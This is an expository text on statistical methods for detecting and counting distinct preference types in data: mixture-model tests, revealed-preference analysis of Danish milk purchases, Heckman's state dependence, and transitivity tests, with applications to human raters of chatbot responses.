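The test rejects the one-type model if U exceeds 1/α, where α is the desired size. For a 5 percent test, the second half of the data must be more than 20 times as likely under the two-type model as under the one-type model.

If there is really one type, the best one-type fit gives the second half of the data at least as high a likelihood as the true model does, so U can't be larger than the ratio of the two-type likelihood to the true likelihood. That ratio averages 1, because weighting each possible dataset by its true probability cancels the denominator and leaves the two-type probabilities, which add up to 1. U therefore averages at most 1, and because it is never negative, it can exceed 20 at most 5 percent of the time. This bound holds for any sample size, and a similar argument covers tests of M types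 against M + 1.

The drawback of universal inference is lower power. In an earlier example, opposed types of rater follow their taste 70 percent of the time, and each rater answers an evenly split comparison twice. A direct test on the number of matching answers needs about 105 raters to detect the types half the time. Universal inference needs at least 470, even if the first half of the data gives a perfect estimate of the types.

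An analyst would also have to change the lottery model before using this method. The model has a separate error size for each participant, so fitting it to the first half of the participants doesn't estimate the error sizes of the second half. The analyst could instead model how error sizes vary across people.

### How many labels each rater must give

Two labels per rater can show that raters differ, but they can't identify the types. Suppose each rater answers several pairs that are similar enough that the order of the answers carries no information. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen rater picks the concise response every time, for four populations in which the average chance of picking it on a single pair is 50 percent.

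| Population | Two labels | Three labels | Four labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half choose it 70% of the time, half 30% | 29.0% | 18.5% | 12.4% |
| A fifth choose it 90% of the time, the rest 40% | 29.0% | 19.7% | 15.2% |
| 8% always choose it, 8% never do, 84% toss a coin | 29.0% | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| A smooth, symmetric (beta) spread of tastes | 29.0% | 18.5% | 12.6% |

If every rater tossed a coin, the figure for two labels would be 25 percent, so two labels are enough to detect heterogeneity in all four cases. They can't distinguish the populations from one another, because the figure depends only on the mean and variance, which are the same in all four.

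A model with two types has three unknowns: the share of one type and each type's chance of choosing the concise response. Each label per rater adds one equation, so three labels are enough to identify the two types. In general, m types have m chances and m − 1 free shares, so an analyst needs 2m − 1 labels per rater, or nine for five types.

Identification doesn't guarantee precision. Separating the first two populations with three labels per rater would take about 600 raters for 80 percent power.

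The condition also assumes that the analyst knows the number of types. With three labels per rater, the first, third and fourth populations produce exactly the same data, although the first has two types, the third has three and the fourth has a continuous spread. Four labels distinguish them in principle, but separating the first from the fourth would take about 5,000 raters. Dozens of labels per rater make the task much easier, because the counts from two distinct types form two separate peaks. When answers form a sequence, the rank of a table of joint probabilities can also give a lower bound on the number of types.

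### Information criteria and clustering scores

Many analysts choose the number of types with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = −2 log L + (number of parameters) × log n

BIC selects the model with the lowest value, without setting a false-alarm rate. With 100 normal measurements of known variance, a second type adds two parameters, so BIC accepts it only if twice the log-likelihood rises by more than 2 × log 100 = 9.2. In simulations by Gu and colleagues, this increase exceeded 8.55 in only 1 percent of samples from a one-type population, even though their test allowed any number of types. BIC is therefore much stricter than a 5 percent test in this case and can easily miss a type that is small or similar to the other.

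BIC's n is also ambiguous when each person gives many answers. In the 2003 Zurich data, for BIC to favor two types over one, the second type would have to raise twice the log-likelihood by 36 if n is the 179 people, or by 64 if n is the 8,906 answers. The usual derivation of BIC also assumes that the data identify every parameter, but they don't when the model has too many types.

Clustering scores such as entropy measure how clear or well separated the groups are, but entropy can be low even when there are no groups. Suppose raters' chances of choosing the concise response are spread evenly between 20 and 80 percent, and each rater answers 50 comparisons. The best two-type model puts the types at about 35 and 65 percent. It assigns about 90 percent of raters to one of the types with a probability of at least 92 percent. These are the raters who choose the concise response at most 23 times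 or at least 27 times. The clear assignments in the lottery experiments, where each person gave 28 to 50 answers, are therefore weak evidence for distinct types.

### Distinct types or a continuous spread

In this evenly spread population, a test of one type against two would correctly reject one type. With more data, a test of two against three would also reject two, and the estimated number of types would keep growing. The nonparametric method can't show whether the population consists of a few types either. Gu and colleagues note that its best fit has only a few distinct values even when the true distribution is smooth.

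The lottery data show signs of a continuous spread within the larger group. Bruhin and colleagues describe this group's distortions of probability as varying in strength. They also pooled the experiments and fitted three types separately to men and women. The table shows the decision weights calculated from their estimates for gains.

| Type | Share | Weight on a 10% chance | Weight on a 50% chance | Weight on a 90% chance |
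|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, near-linear | 18% | 10% | 48% | 88% |
| Men, prospect theory I | 33% | 34% | 47% | 61% |
| Men, prospect theory II | 49% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Women, near-linear | 24% | 14% | 48% | 84% |
| Women, prospect theory I | 37% | 36% | 54% | 70% |
| Women, prospect theory II | 39% | 27% | 41% | 56% |

The near-linear group makes up roughly a fifth of both samples, which supports treating it as a group of its own. Adding a third type splits the remaining people differently for men and women. Among men, the two prospect-theory types treat even chances alike but differ in how strongly they distort small and large ones. Among women, one type gives almost every chance of winning more weight than the other does. A continuous spread could easily produce this pattern, since the model would split it wherever that most improved the fit. The estimates are also imprecise, so the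 contrast with men could be due to chance. The two types of women have δ values of 1.15 and 0.69, with standard errors of 0.25 and 0.22.

Gender accounts for some of the variation. In models with a single type, women's γ for gains is lower than men's by 0.11 to 0.19, depending on the experiment. A test that ignored gender might reject a single type partly because of this difference, even though gender is recorded in the data.

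Models can be compared more directly by how well they predict new choices. In a study of how people share money with others, the economist Ernst Fehr and his co-authors found three types. Separate estimates for each individual predicted new choices only slightly better than the three-type model did, which suggests that the types capture most of what is useful for prediction. But individual estimates are noisy, which may cancel out the benefit of their extra detail. A fairer comparison would be with a model that has a continuous distribution of preferences, which pulls each person's estimate towards the average. The model that gives new people's answers the higher likelihood describes the population better.

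### Counting types in alignment data

The studies of chatbot preferences in the preceding sections do not formally test how many types there are. Shen and colleagues set the number in advance, and Shashidhar and colleagues used two clusters.

The Reddit summary comparisons would be a natural place to try such a test, because each rater gave far more labels than the minimum. But with only 40 raters, a type with a 5 percent share would have about two members.

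As with the artificial-variable test, an analyst could use a small model whose inputs are a reward model's predicted log-odds and the difference in length. The one-type model would give all raters the same coefficient for length, and the two-type model would allow two different coefficients. Both would correct any average error the reward model makes about length, so that this error would not be mistaken for a second type. The analyst would then set the test's threshold with a parametric bootstrap.

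Universal inference would almost never reject if the one-type models were large neural networks, although it seems attractive for them because it doesn't require a limiting distribution. The denominator of U is the highest likelihood that any one-type model can reach on the second half of the data. A large network can fit those labels almost perfectly, so U would be close to zero. To use the test, the analyst would have to freeze the network and compare small models built on its outputs.

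## Career histories: types in sequences of decisions

Each choice in a career affects the later ones, whereas in the lottery experiments one answer did not change the next lottery. A man who has spent five years in an office can earn more there than one who has spent them in a factory, so the two may choose different jobs even if they had the same tastes and talents at 16. An analyst looking for types in such records has to separate lasting differences between people from the effects of their earlier choices.

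### Four types of young men

*The Career Decisions of Young Men* (Keane and Wolpin, 1997) uses 11 years of data from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth on about 1,400 white American men, observed from age 16. Each year, a man attends school, works in a white-collar or blue-collar job, serves in the military, or stays at home.

In their model, men value each option by its immediate reward plus the expected value of the position it leads to, so a badly paid year of white-collar work can be worthwhile if it raises later white-collar wages. Each man belongs to one of four types from age 16. The types differ in their skills in each occupation and in how much they value school and home. One type tends to stay in school longest and go into white-collar work, while another spends an unusual amount of time at home.

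Keane and Wolpin estimate that these unobserved differences at 16 account for about 90 percent of the variance in lifetime utility. The figure depends on their assumption that random shocks are independent across years. A man's three-year illness violates this assumption, and the model will tend to attribute its effects to his type or work experience.

They chose the number of types instead of testing it. Hao and Kasahara, who cite the study as an application of mixture models, warn that choosing the number arbitrarily can overstate or understate how much people differ. Hao and Kasahara's likelihood-ratio test does not directly apply to these careers, because it assumes that a person's outcomes in different years are independent once the type is known.

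### Why people repeat their choices

Women who worked last year are more likely to work this year. In *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, Heckman (1981) distinguishes two explanations. Under **state dependence**, working changes something that affects the next decision, such as a woman's skills, wage or taste for work. Under **heterogeneity**, some women were always more likely to work, and having worked last year is only a sign of this.

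Suppose half of a population chooses A with probability 0.9 every year and the other half with probability 0.2. Past choices don't affect later ones. Yet people who chose A last year choose it again 77 percent of the time, while those who chose B switch to A 28 percent of the time. Heckman calls this pattern spurious state dependence.

He illustrates the mechanisms with urns of red and black balls, where drawing a red ball means working that year. With heterogeneity, people have different urns and put each ball back after drawing it. With state dependence, everyone starts with the same urn, but drawing a red ball adds more red balls. In an intermediate case, someone regularly replaces some of the balls in each urn at random, whatever its owner drew. Past draws then help predict the next one, but older draws help less.

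Heckman applied a model that allows for all of these to white married women in a US panel survey. Among women aged 45–59, the estimated effect of recent work experience was 1.46 when unobserved differences were ignored and 0.136 when they were allowed for. A model that ignored both unobserved differences and recent experience predicted that 36 of the 198 women would never work between 1971 and 1973 and that 37 would work every year. In fact, 96 never worked and 76 worked every year.

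### The order of choices

The order of people's choices provides a simple test. Suppose a person chooses A with probability q in each of four periods, independently of earlier choices. Any order with two As and two Bs then has probability q²(1 − q)², so the six possible orders are equally likely. This remains true in a population where q varies from person to person, because the six probabilities are equal for each person and so their averages are equal too.

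Now suppose that everyone starts with A or B at random and then repeats the previous choice 80 percent of the time. The table shows the orders among people who choose A exactly twice.

| Order | Fixed preferences | Repeating the last choice 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| AABB or BBAA | 33% | 76% |
| ABBA or BAAB | 33% | 19% |
| ABAB or BABA | 33% | 5% |

An excess of AABB and BBAA is therefore evidence of something other than fixed preferences.

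The test requires stationarity: each person's chance of choosing A must stay the same throughout. If everyone's chance fell from 80 percent in the first two periods to 20 percent in the last two, about 80 percent of the people with two As would have the order AABB, even though their choices were independent. A shared trend like this makes BBAA very rare, whereas a tendency to repeat the previous choice makes both orders common.

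Heckman's data allow the same test over three years. If preferences are fixed, a third of the women who worked in exactly one year should have worked in the middle year, and a third of those who missed exactly one year should have missed the middle year. His comparison model with fixed differences between women accordingly predicts 4.1 women for each possible order with one year of work and 3.6 for each with two. The actual counts for 1968 to 1970 were as follows.

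| Years worked | Women aged 30–44 | Women aged 45–59 |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 only | 12 | 4 |
| 1969 only | 4 | 5 |
| 1970 only | 16 | 5 |
| 1968 and 1969 | 24 | 8 |
| 1968 and 1970 | 5 | 1 |
| 1969 and 1970 | 20 | 10 |

Among the younger women, 9 of these 81 histories have an isolated middle year, compared with an expected 27. If preferences were fixed, a count this low would occur about four times in a million. Among the older women, 6 of 33 histories have one, with a p-value of about 0.04.

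A bad year for jobs can't explain the younger women's histories. If 1969 had been a bad year, few women would have worked only in 1969, but many would have worked in 1968 and 1970 and not in 1969. In the data, both patterns are rare.

Part of the clustering may come from how Heckman defines work. A woman counts as working in a year if she worked for money at any time during it, so one job from November to February counts as work in two consecutive years. Children growing up could also cause clustering, since a mother may be more likely to work once her youngest child starts school.

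The test can't distinguish state dependence from drifting preferences. Suppose everyone always follows their current taste, which has a 20 percent chance of reversing between periods. Past choices then have no effect, but each order of choices is exactly as likely as it would be if people had an 80 percent chance of repeating their last choice.

Heckman's estimates suggest that drift is important. For the older women, the unobserved influences on work have a correlation of about 0.92 between consecutive years and 0.85 between years two apart. Permanent differences combined with independent yearly shocks would give the same correlation at both intervals. With steady drift, the two-year correlation would be the product of the two one-year correlations, 0.915 × 0.918 = 0.84, close to the estimated 0.85. Heckman finds some evidence that recent experience affects the older women's decisions but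 none for the younger women, whose histories are more strongly clustered, so strong clustering does not reliably indicate how much past choices matter.

An experiment could separate the explanations. If people randomly chosen to receive a one-year wage subsidy are still more likely to work than the others after it ends, drifting tastes can't be the cause, because both groups' tastes would have drifted in the same way without the subsidy.

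### A lower bound on the number of types

If choices are independent once a person's type is known, an analyst can find a minimum number of types without assuming a particular model of choice. For people of one type, the probability of any pair of choices in two years is the probability of the first choice in year 1 times the probability of the second in year 2. Every row in a table of these probabilities is therefore a multiple of the same row, so the table has rank one.

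A population with M types produces a weighted sum of M such tables, and the rank of this sum can't exceed M. If the population's table has rank three, for example, there must be at least three types. *Non-parametric identification and estimation of the number of components in multivariate mixtures* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2014) uses this to estimate a lower bound on the number of types.

The two equally common types who choose A with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 give this table:

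| | A in year 2 | B in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A in year 1 | 0.425 | 0.125 |
| B in year 1 | 0.125 | 0.325 |

The upper-left cell, for example, is (0.9² + 0.2²) / 2 = 0.425. The determinant is

0.425 × 0.325 − 0.125 × 0.125 = 0.1225

The determinant would be zero if there were only one type, so there are at least two. In this example it also equals the variance of people's chances of choosing A, which is 0.35² because each type's chance is 0.35 away from the average of 0.55.

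Unlike the order test, the rank argument doesn't require stationarity. Each type's choice probabilities may change from year to year, as long as one year's choice doesn't affect another's.

A table with two options cannot show more than two types. Keane and Wolpin's five options could show up to five. But the rank can be lower than the number of types, because a type whose probabilities are an average of two other types' probabilities does not raise it. For continuous outcomes such as wages, the analyst must first divide the range into intervals. As *Estimation of the number of mixture components* (2019) explains, the resulting tables still have rank no higher than the number of types, but a poor choice of intervals can hide some types.

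With real data, sampling noise gives almost every table full rank, so the analyst has to test whether the apparent rank could be due to chance. For two options, this is the standard chi-squared test of independence. If 200 people produced exactly the proportions above, the statistic would be 49, far above the 5 percent threshold of 3.84. For larger tables, the analyst can split the table into rank-one pieces, ordered from largest to smallest, whose sizes are called singular values. To test for rank r, the analyst checks whether the singular values after the first r are larger than sampling error would produce. The analyst starts with r = 1 and raises r until the test no longer rejects that rank.

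The argument fails if shocks persist, because persistent shocks link the two years even among people of one type. If everyone's taste has a 20 percent chance of reversing each year, the table has 0.4 in both diagonal cells and 0.1 in the other two. Its determinant is 0.15, larger than in the example with two real types, although nobody differs permanently from anyone else.

Comparing years that are further apart helps detect this. With reversing tastes, the determinant falls from 0.15 for consecutive years to about 0.02 for years five apart. With two fixed types, it stays at 0.1225. For the younger women in Heckman's data, it is 0.19 for 1968 and 1969, 0.18 for 1969 and 1970, and 0.14 for 1968 and 1970. If work depended only on the previous year, the last figure would be about 0.13. The small difference could be chance, so this comparison can't show whether the women also differ in lasting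 ways.

Longer records let analysts allow for state dependence. *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2009) shows that three periods can be enough to identify the types in a simple case. The recorded circumstances must take at least as many values as there are types, and changes in them must affect the types' choices differently enough. If past choices matter, the types can still be identified from six or more periods, provided the process is stationary and only the most recent period affects the next one. The career data cover 11 years, which is long enough, but choices between school and work change with age, and experience accumulates over many years.

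### What carries over to demonstrations

A career record is a demonstration, so Heckman's analysis tests for heterogeneity in human demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward function from such records. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes both this method and structural estimation, the approach Keane and Wolpin use, as ways to infer preferences from observed behaviour.

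Demonstrators often act in different situations, or states. Suppose all drivers brake at 90 percent of busy junctions and 20 percent of quiet ones. If half the recordings come from a busy town and half from a quiet one, a table of each driver's actions at two junctions has a determinant of 0.1225, the same as the table for two types. Within each town, the determinant is zero. An analyst should therefore compare drivers only in similar states, or use a model that predicts the action from the state.

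The score test for the Vienna students suits the second approach. In place of the pooled model, the analyst fits all demonstrators with one policy that gives the probability of each action in each state. If everyone follows that policy, the products of a person's residuals average zero even when earlier actions lead to different later states, because the policy already accounts for the current state. If the products are positive but shrink as the decisions get further apart, a temporary influence such as tiredness is more likely than a lasting preference.

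This only works if the recorded state captures every way past actions affect current choices. A driver who has just had a near miss may brake more for the next ten minutes, but a record of positions and speeds at each junction would not include the near miss. Recordings that begin partway through a task also leave out earlier actions. The women in Heckman's study had already worked for different numbers of years when the survey began, so he had to predict their earlier experience from their other characteristics.

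The order test is harder to use within a single demonstration. A cook who has chopped onions will usually fry them next, so the order of actions reflects the task. The test works better on separate episodes that begin in the same state, such as repeated drives along one simulated route. Developers who collect demonstrations in a simulator can also assign the first action at random. If drivers who were assigned the motorway on their first trip choose it more often than other drivers on later trips, the first trip influenced them, because their tastes didn't determine who was assigned it.

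Even lasting differences between demonstrators may reflect skill rather than preference. Keane and Wolpin observed wages, which helped them distinguish men who earned little in offices from men who disliked office work. A driver who never overtakes may value safety or lack the skill to overtake, and a model that assumes everyone has the same skill would attribute the behaviour to preference in either case.

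## Milk purchases in Denmark: the fewest preferences that explain the choices

The mixture models for lotteries and careers assume a formula for how likely people are to make each choice. If the formula is wrong, extra types may only make up for its errors. In *How many types are there?*, Crawford and Pendakur (2013) use no such formula. They look for the fewest preferences that can explain every choice without random errors.

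The main sample in Liang's *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data* (2016) covers 500 Danish households and records how much of six kinds of milk each one bought over a month, and at what prices. There is only one observation per household, so no household can contradict itself, and evidence of different preferences has to come from comparing households.

### When two purchases contradict each other

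A purchase reveals a preference for the chosen bundle over any other bundle that would have cost the same or less. In this made-up example, prices are in kroner per litre.

| | Household 1 | Household 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of whole milk | 10 | 5 |
| Price of skimmed milk | 5 | 10 |
| Purchase | 4 litres whole, 1 skimmed | 1 litre whole, 4 skimmed |
| Cost of this purchase | 45 | 45 |
| Cost of the other household's purchase at these prices | 30 | 30 |

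Household 1 could have bought household 2's milk and had 15 kroner left to buy more. If both households had the same utility function and preferred more milk to less, household 1's bundle would have to give more utility than household 2's. But household 2 could also have bought household 1's milk with 15 kroner to spare, which implies the opposite. The two households therefore can't share a utility function.

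If the households had swapped bundles, each would have bought mostly the kind of milk that was cheap for it. Neither could then have bought the other's bundle with the money it spent, so we couldn't tell from the purchases whether their tastes differ.

Contradictions can also involve longer chains. Suppose household 1 could have afforded household 2's bundle, household 2 could have afforded household 3's, and household 3 could have afforded household 1's with money to spare. Then no single utility function explains all three purchases. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out every such cycle. According to Afriat's theorem, some well-behaved utility function explains a set of purchases if and only if the purchases satisfy GARP. An analyst can therefore check for cycles instead of searching through utility functions.

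### Splitting the households into types

A type is now a group of households whose purchases, taken together, satisfy GARP. Liang reports how many households' purchases Crawford and Pendakur could explain with different numbers of types.

| Types allowed | Households explained | Households left over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 321 (64%) | 179 |
| 2 | 421 (84%) | 79 |
| 4 | 492 (98%) | 8 |
| 5 | 500 (100%) | 0 |

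Crawford and Pendakur conclude that it takes four or five types to explain all 500 observations, which they consider remarkably few. This number is a minimum, so all 500 households could have different utility functions, as long as their purchases rarely reveal the differences.

The result is a range because the exact minimum is hard to compute. There are 2⁴⁹⁹ ways to split 500 households into just two groups, a number with 151 digits. Cosaert (2019), in *What Types are There?*, shows that the problem is equivalent to graph colouring if the analyst considers only contradictions between two households. Each household is a point, and a line joins any two that contradict each other. The minimum number of types is the fewest colours needed to colour the points so that no line joins two of the same colour. No known method solves every large colouring problem quickly. Contradictions can also involve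 three or more households that are compatible in pairs but not all together, which makes the task harder.

Bounds on the number of types are easier to find than the exact minimum. For an upper bound, an analyst can take the households in random order and put each one into the first group where it creates no cycle, starting a new group when no existing one works. If this produces five groups, five types are enough, and another order may produce fewer. For a lower bound, the analyst looks for a set of households in which every pair made contradictory choices. If there are four households in the set, each must belong to a different type, so at least four types are needed.

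There may be many ways to split households into the same number of groups, so the number doesn't determine which households belong together. Cosaert uses cluster analysis to assign people to types, and applies the approach to Dutch labour supply data.

### Rankings instead of utility functions

Crawford and Pendakur note that their approach extends to any model of choice with a revealed-preference condition. The survey *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) gives a version of GARP for choices from sets other than ordinary budgets. For raters who compare responses, the corresponding problem is to find the fewest rankings such that each rater's answers all fit one of them.

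Suppose four raters each answer two of the three possible comparisons between responses A, B and C.

| Rater | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A over B | B over C |
| 2 | B over C | A over C |
| 3 | C over B | B over A |
| 4 | C over A | C over B |

The ranking A, B, C fits raters 1 and 2, and the reverse ranking fits raters 3 and 4. One ranking can't fit everyone, because raters 1 and 3 give opposite answers about B and C, so the minimum is two.

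If rater 2 clicks on the wrong response in the second comparison and so chooses C over A, the only ranking that fits rater 2 becomes B, C, A. Rater 1 can't share this ranking. Rater 1 never compared A with C directly, but choosing A over B and B over C implies A over C. Raters 3 and 4 can't share it either, because they chose C over B, so the minimum number of types rises from two to three.

In larger samples, random errors are almost certain to add types to the count. Suppose 100 raters all rank the responses A, B, C, answer all three comparisons, and get each one wrong 5 percent of the time. There is about a 98 percent chance that at least one rater's answers will fit only B, A, C and at least one other's only A, C, B. The count will then be at least three, although all the raters have the same preferences. Another four or five raters will typically give circular answers that no ranking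 fits. A statistical test of the number of mixture components doesn't have this problem if its model allows for random errors.

### Allowing for errors

The analyst can leave some answers unexplained. In the example with the slip, one ranking explains at most five of the eight answers, two explain seven, and three explain all eight, so the third ranking accounts for only one more answer.

Liang turns this comparison into a rule. Let εₖ be the smallest number of choices that k preferences leave unexplained. The analyst chooses the k that minimises

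k + λεₖ, with λ = 1 / (p̄n)

A further preference is worth adding only if it explains more than p̄n choices that would otherwise count as errors, where n is the number of choices and p̄ is slightly above the probability of an error. The reasoning is that a real difference in preference produces the same kind of contradiction repeatedly, whereas errors are scattered.

In the milk data, the fifth type explains only eight more households. Liang points out that the rule drops this type if the assumed error rate is at least 1.6 percent, because 1.6 percent of the 500 households is eight. The same calculation gives two types at an error rate of 15 percent and one at 20 percent. The number of types therefore depends heavily on the error rate, which can't be estimated from these data because each household appears only once.

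Repeat labels would help estimate the error rate. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who judged the same two chatbot answers again made the same choice 68 percent of the time. If they had fixed preferences and made independent errors, their error rate would be 20 percent, with both choices right 64 percent of the time and both wrong 4 percent. Liang proves that the rule finds the correct number of preferences in large samples if errors are rare enough and the preferences lead to different enough choices. An error rate of 20 percent can satisfy these conditions with two preferences, but not with three or more.

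An analyst can also use purchases to measure the size of errors. The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) is the largest fraction, at most 1, by which the analyst can multiply the households' budgets and leave no contradictions. In the example with two households, it is 30/45, or 0.67. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) applies GARP and the CCEI to the choices of OpenAI's GPT, which tests the consistency of a model's own choices rather than differences between human raters. A click on one of two responses has no price, so the index has no direct counterpart in preference labels.

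### Several rankings for one person

The idea of counting preferences comes from work on individuals. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) consider an analyst who sees what one person chooses from every subset of some set of options but knows nothing about the context. A person with a single ranking who picks an option from a set will also pick it from any subset that contains it. Suppose a rater picks the long response from a short, a medium and a long one, but picks the short response when the medium one is removed. No single ranking explains both choices, but two do, if each choice only has to be the best option under one of them. The rater may have used different standards in the two situations, so needing two rankings doesn't mean there are two types of rater.

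Without rater identities, the minimum number of rankings that explain the choices gives very little information. When a rater compares two responses, the answer agrees with either a given ranking or its reverse, so two rankings explain any set of anonymous comparisons. The number is somewhat more informative when raters choose from larger sets. With n responses, n rankings are always enough, since each response can be at the top of one of them, and Kalai and colleagues derive the smallest number that is enough for every pattern of choices.

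Liang gives an example in which three preferences look like two. Suppose a population contains people with the rankings A > B > C, A > C > B, and C > B > A. If each choice is considered separately, the first and last rankings can explain all of them. If the data link each person's choices, the second ranking can be detected, because someone who chooses A over B and C over B fits neither of the other two.

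Other models let several utility functions jointly determine each choice, as if a person had several selves. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* shows that, under one further assumption, such models generically need at most five "reasons" for every "mistake". According to Liang, multi-self models can't be refuted unless the analyst limits the number of selves in advance.

### Testing whether any mixture of types would do

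In *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, Kitamura and Stoye (2016) test the null hypothesis that each person chooses consistently according to some utility function. This hypothesis already allows unlimited heterogeneity, because the population can contain any mixture of such people. The analyst needs only the distribution of choices at each set of prices, so can sample different people each time.

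Suppose everyone in a population spends 45 kroner on milk each month. In January whole milk costs 10 kroner a litre and skimmed milk 5, and in February the prices are reversed. Someone who buys more than 3 litres of whole milk in January could have bought the same bundle for less in February. Someone who buys more than 3 litres of skimmed milk in February could have bought that bundle for less in January. Nobody with a stable utility function makes both purchases, for the same reason that the two households in the first example can't share a utility function. So if everyone's utility function is stable, the share of people who make the first purchase and the share who make the second can't add up to more than 100 percent.

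If the shares are 60 and 30 percent, the test doesn't reject the null hypothesis, even though people's preferences may differ. For example, 60 percent of people might love whole milk, 30 percent might love skimmed milk, and the other 10 percent might buy whichever is cheaper. If the shares are 60 and 55 percent, at least 15 percent of people must have made both purchases, and no mixture of consistent people can account for that.

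A rejection therefore suggests that some people choose inconsistently, or that preferences in the population changed between the two months, and is not evidence of heterogeneity. With more sets of prices, the analyst lists every consistent pattern of choices and finds the mixture of patterns that comes closest to the observed shares. The test statistic measures the distance between that mixture and the observed shares. Because a pattern can't have a negative share, the statistic doesn't follow the usual chi-squared distribution, so Kitamura and Stoye use a bootstrap. When raters compare pairs of responses, the same null hypothesis implies inequalities between the vote shares on different pairs.

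### How much the data could have ruled out

The number of types may be small only because the data left little room for contradictions. If all the Danish households had faced the same prices, one type would have explained every purchase. A household that spent more could have afforded the bundle of one that spent less, but not the reverse, so there could be no cycles. Five types are therefore enough for 500 households partly because of how much the prices varied.

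An analyst can check this by replacing each household's purchase with a random one of the same cost and counting types again. If only about five types were also enough to explain the random purchases, the original count would be almost no evidence about tastes.

In chatbot data, the number of types needed to explain the answers depends on how many comparisons raters share. PRISM raters share hardly any, so with unrestricted rankings one type would fit almost all of their answers, even if their tastes had nothing in common.

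MultiPref has the opposite problem. If its response pairs had been assigned at random, any two of its roughly 200 raters would have judged about three of the same pairs. Suppose all raters have the same preferences but a 10 percent chance of choosing the less popular response. Two raters would then disagree on 18 percent of the pairs they both judged, and about 40 percent of the time they would disagree on at least one. By a rough calculation, explaining all the answers would take more than a dozen types. PRISM would therefore seem to have one type and MultiPref more than a dozen, regardless of their raters' preferences.

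If raters judged different responses, an analyst can compare the raters only through features that the responses share. *A nonparametric characteristics model of the demand for milk* (Andersen, Blow and colleagues, 2003) takes a similar approach to milk purchases. In the paper's model, households care about characteristics such as fat content and taste, not the particular kind of milk. When there are fewer characteristics than kinds of milk, the model rules out some patterns of purchases.

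For chatbot responses, the analyst might require each type to have a fixed weight for length and another for formatting. Two choices between equally formatted responses would then contradict each other if one rater chose the longer response and another rater, given a different prompt, chose the shorter one. But the second rater may have chosen the shorter response because the longer one contained a mistake. If accuracy isn't among the features, the analyst has to count that choice as an error or add a type to explain it.

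## Gambles and graphic designs: transitivity violations and majority cycles

Suppose a third of raters rank three responses a, b, c from best to worst, another third rank them b, c, a, and the rest rank them c, a, b. Two thirds prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. These preferences form a majority cycle, even though each rater's own preferences are transitive. Each majority has odds of 2 to 1, so the odds around the cycle multiply to 8. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they must multiply to 1, because the log odds are score differences and the three differences add up to zero.

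The minimum number of rankings needed to explain everyone's choices is not very informative unless the data show which answers came from the same rater. A majority cycle is visible in anonymous vote shares, but it doesn't prove that there are different types of rater, because one person can produce the same shares. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) describe a student who offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places, 30 times for each pair. The adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. She teaches in three buildings and always picks the place closer to where she is teaching that day, so a hidden context, the building, produces the cycle.

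### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Let P(a,b) be the probability that a rater chooses a over b. **Weak stochastic transitivity** requires that if P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both at least 50 percent, then P(a,c) is too. A majority cycle violates it. **Strong stochastic transitivity** also requires P(a,c) to be at least as large as both of the other probabilities. *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom* tests both conditions on monkeys that choose between rewards of different sizes.

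The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions, as does any model in which a larger score difference never makes the higher-scored item less likely to win. For example, *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) presents a model that learns the curve that turns score differences into probabilities instead of assuming a logistic one. A violation of strong stochastic transitivity therefore can't result from assuming the wrong curve, though odds that don't multiply to 1 can.

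However, strong stochastic transitivity is less sensitive to differences between raters. The earlier vote shares of 70, 70 and 74 percent satisfy it, even though half the raters in that population chose at random and the odds around the circle multiply to about 1.9.

### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce violations of weak stochastic transitivity in individuals. He used five gambles, a to e. Gamble a offered a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, so gamble e offered an 11/24 chance of $4.00. The expected value rose from $1.46 for gamble a to $1.83 for gamble e.

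Participants saw the prizes as numbers but the chances only as black sectors on a disc. Tversky expected some of them to ignore the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize. He expected the same people to notice the difference in probability between a and e and choose e, which would make their choices cyclic.

Tversky invited 18 Harvard students to a preliminary session and kept the eight whose choices showed signs of this pattern. These eight compared every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks, with other gambles mixed in to make their answers harder to remember. The first participant chose a over b 75 percent of the time, b over c 85 percent, c over d 80 percent, d over e 85 percent, and e over a 85 percent. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly at the 5 percent level by Tversky's test. In an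 interview, one participant described the rule Tversky had predicted, but when asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

Because Tversky selected the participants for this pattern, the experiment can't show how common it is. He wanted to know whether reliable intransitivity was possible.

### The triangle inequality

The adviser also violates weak stochastic transitivity, although she follows a ranking every day. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore propose testing instead whether any mixture of rankings could produce the observed choices.

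A ranking of three options can agree with at most two of the statements "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a", because agreeing with all three would make a circle. It must agree with at least one, because disagreeing with all three would make the reverse circle. For any mixture of rankings, therefore,

1 ≤ P(a,b) + P(b,c) + P(c,a) ≤ 2

The three equal types in the opening example reach exactly 2. A person who always chooses in a circle reaches 3.

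A person can violate the triangle inequality without violating weak stochastic transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a second adviser who chooses A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent and A over C 70 percent. His choices contain no majority cycle, but the proportions for A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which exceeds the triangle inequality's limit of 2. If he followed a ranking each time, he would choose A over C at least 80 percent of the time.

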